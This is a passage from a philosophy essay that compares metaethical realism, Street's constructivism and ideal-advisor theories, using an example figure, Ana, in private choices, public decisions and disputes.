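A realist can turn the regress into an argument for realism. If every evaluation needed a setting, nobody would ever have a reason to favour one answer over another. But people clearly do have such reasons, for example to avoid agony. So some evaluations must be true without a setting, and the original argument's first step is false. The realist can then explain why some settings are better than others: Ana's preferences are evidence about which life is better, and they are better evidence in some states of mind than in others.

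The argument is valid, but Street would deny that people have the kind of reasons it requires. She thinks that Ana has reasons to favour one answer and that they come from Ana's own values. The regress shows only that a setting can't get its authority from an endless series of other settings.

Realists also have to explain how anyone could know about these independent values. As Katzke explains, Street argues that evolution shaped people's moral beliefs for reasons unrelated to whether the beliefs were true, so realists have no good reason to trust them. Chappell, in *Knowing What Matters*, replies that people can start only from the premises that seem true to them, and that doing so is not obviously self-defeating for a realist. He cites Parfit's example of a whimsical despot who demands proof that a clock is right but allows no assumptions about the correct time. Nobody could provide this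 proof, but that is no reason to think the clock is wrong.

Chappell and Street give Ana similar advice, to start from the beliefs and values she already has, but they disagree about what she is doing when she follows it. Chappell thinks she is using fallible beliefs to find out something that doesn't depend on her, while Street thinks her values determine what the right answer is for her.

If values are independent of people, they might have nothing to do with what people care about. Suppose it turned out that the best thing anyone can do is to make as much helium as possible. Ana might understand the proof perfectly and still not care about making helium. Some realists think this couldn't happen, because fully understanding a value would make anyone care about it. But it is hard to explain how learning a fact could make someone care if they had no related concern before.

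### Advisors who can be refused

On Railton's theory, whatever Ana's ideal advisor wants for her is good for her. A more modest view treats improved versions of her as advisors whom she may refuse. Suppose one of them has a brain the size of a galaxy and recommends filling the universe with patterns of light that bounce between tiny mirrors, but can't explain the appeal in terms Ana would understand. Ana would rather have a world of puppies playing in the grass. She would agree with the advisor if she became like it, but this is only one more fact for her to consider. If her ideal self turned out to be cruel, she could reject that self and try to become somebody else.

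On this view, advisors are still useful. Ana would be wise to listen to a version of herself who had seen both lives up close and could describe them in ordinary words. The more alien an advisor becomes, the less reason she has to defer to him. At some point she has to choose without trying to match anyone's verdict, and her choice partly determines what she values from then on.

Defenders of the view admit that they can't fully answer the objection that such a choice must be arbitrary, but they point out that someone choosing a life isn't indifferent, as she would be between two identical tins. Critics reply that Ana would still be choosing in one of her own states, and that the opposite choice might have felt just as much like her own. The modest view therefore doesn't provide a setting with independent authority. It lets Ana stop the regress herself, and she has to stop somewhere because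 she can't take both jobs.

### A private choice, a public decision and a dispute

If Ana only wants a record to enjoy this evening, all three views work well. Street would tell her to go by her own taste. A realist can agree that enjoyment is good, and that Ana's state of mind tonight is good evidence of what she will enjoy. An advisor can recommend the cello suite, and she can ignore him. Private choices are harder when they change the person making them. Suppose a machine produces such intense bliss that everyone who tries it decides nothing else is worth having. By her own values, Ana should stay out, but the advisors who have tried it tell her to go in. A realist would say that one side is mistaken, but would need some way to find out which.

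Public decisions are different because they bind people who may reject the reference person. Suppose a town council follows Ana's informed preferences and builds a concert hall instead of a sports ground, and Ben has to help pay for it. On Street's view, Ana can have a reason to support the hall, but Ben has one only if something he values supports it too. Ana's freedom to reject her advisors' advice and decide how she lives doesn't entitle her to decide for Ben.

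*Constructivism in Metaethics* explains that followers of Kant root moral obligations in the nature of rational agents, so that the obligations bind everyone whatever their desires. This might give Ben a reason not to cheat on his taxes, but it is hard to see how reason alone could require him to share Ana's view of concert halls. A realist can say that if the hall really is better, Ben has a reason to want it. The council would still have to convince him that Ana is a good judge of whether it is better, and that the council has the right to make him pay.

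Countries have faced a similar problem when choosing how to vote. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* describes three such referendums. In 1918, 66.8% of Swiss voters chose to adopt proportional representation. In 1993, 53.6% of New Zealand voters chose to replace first-past-the-post, and in 2011, 67.9% of British voters chose to keep it. More than two-fifths of New Zealand's voters got a system they had voted against. They could still have had a reason to accept it if they thought a majority vote was a fair way to decide. Ben would have a similar reason to accept the hall if he had agreed to let Ana choose, or if he accepted the way the council appointed her.

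Ana and Ben may also argue about whether a recording is beautiful when Ana goes by her own informed taste and Ben goes by a panel of critics. On Street's view, each can look for factual mistakes and inconsistencies in the other's position, or appeal to values they share. If they still disagree, neither has to be wrong by their own standards. A realist who thinks beauty is independent of taste will say that at most one of them is right, though this may not help either persuade the other. If they only need music for a party, they can take turns choosing it without settling the disagreement.

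They couldn't take turns if one of them were Caligula and the dispute were about torture. On Street's view, Ana can oppose him and try to stop him, because her own values give her reason to. But she can't say that he has overlooked a reason if his values are coherent and he has the facts right. A realist can say that he has, but if Clarke-Doane is right, Caligula could agree that he ought not to torture anyone and still ask what to do.
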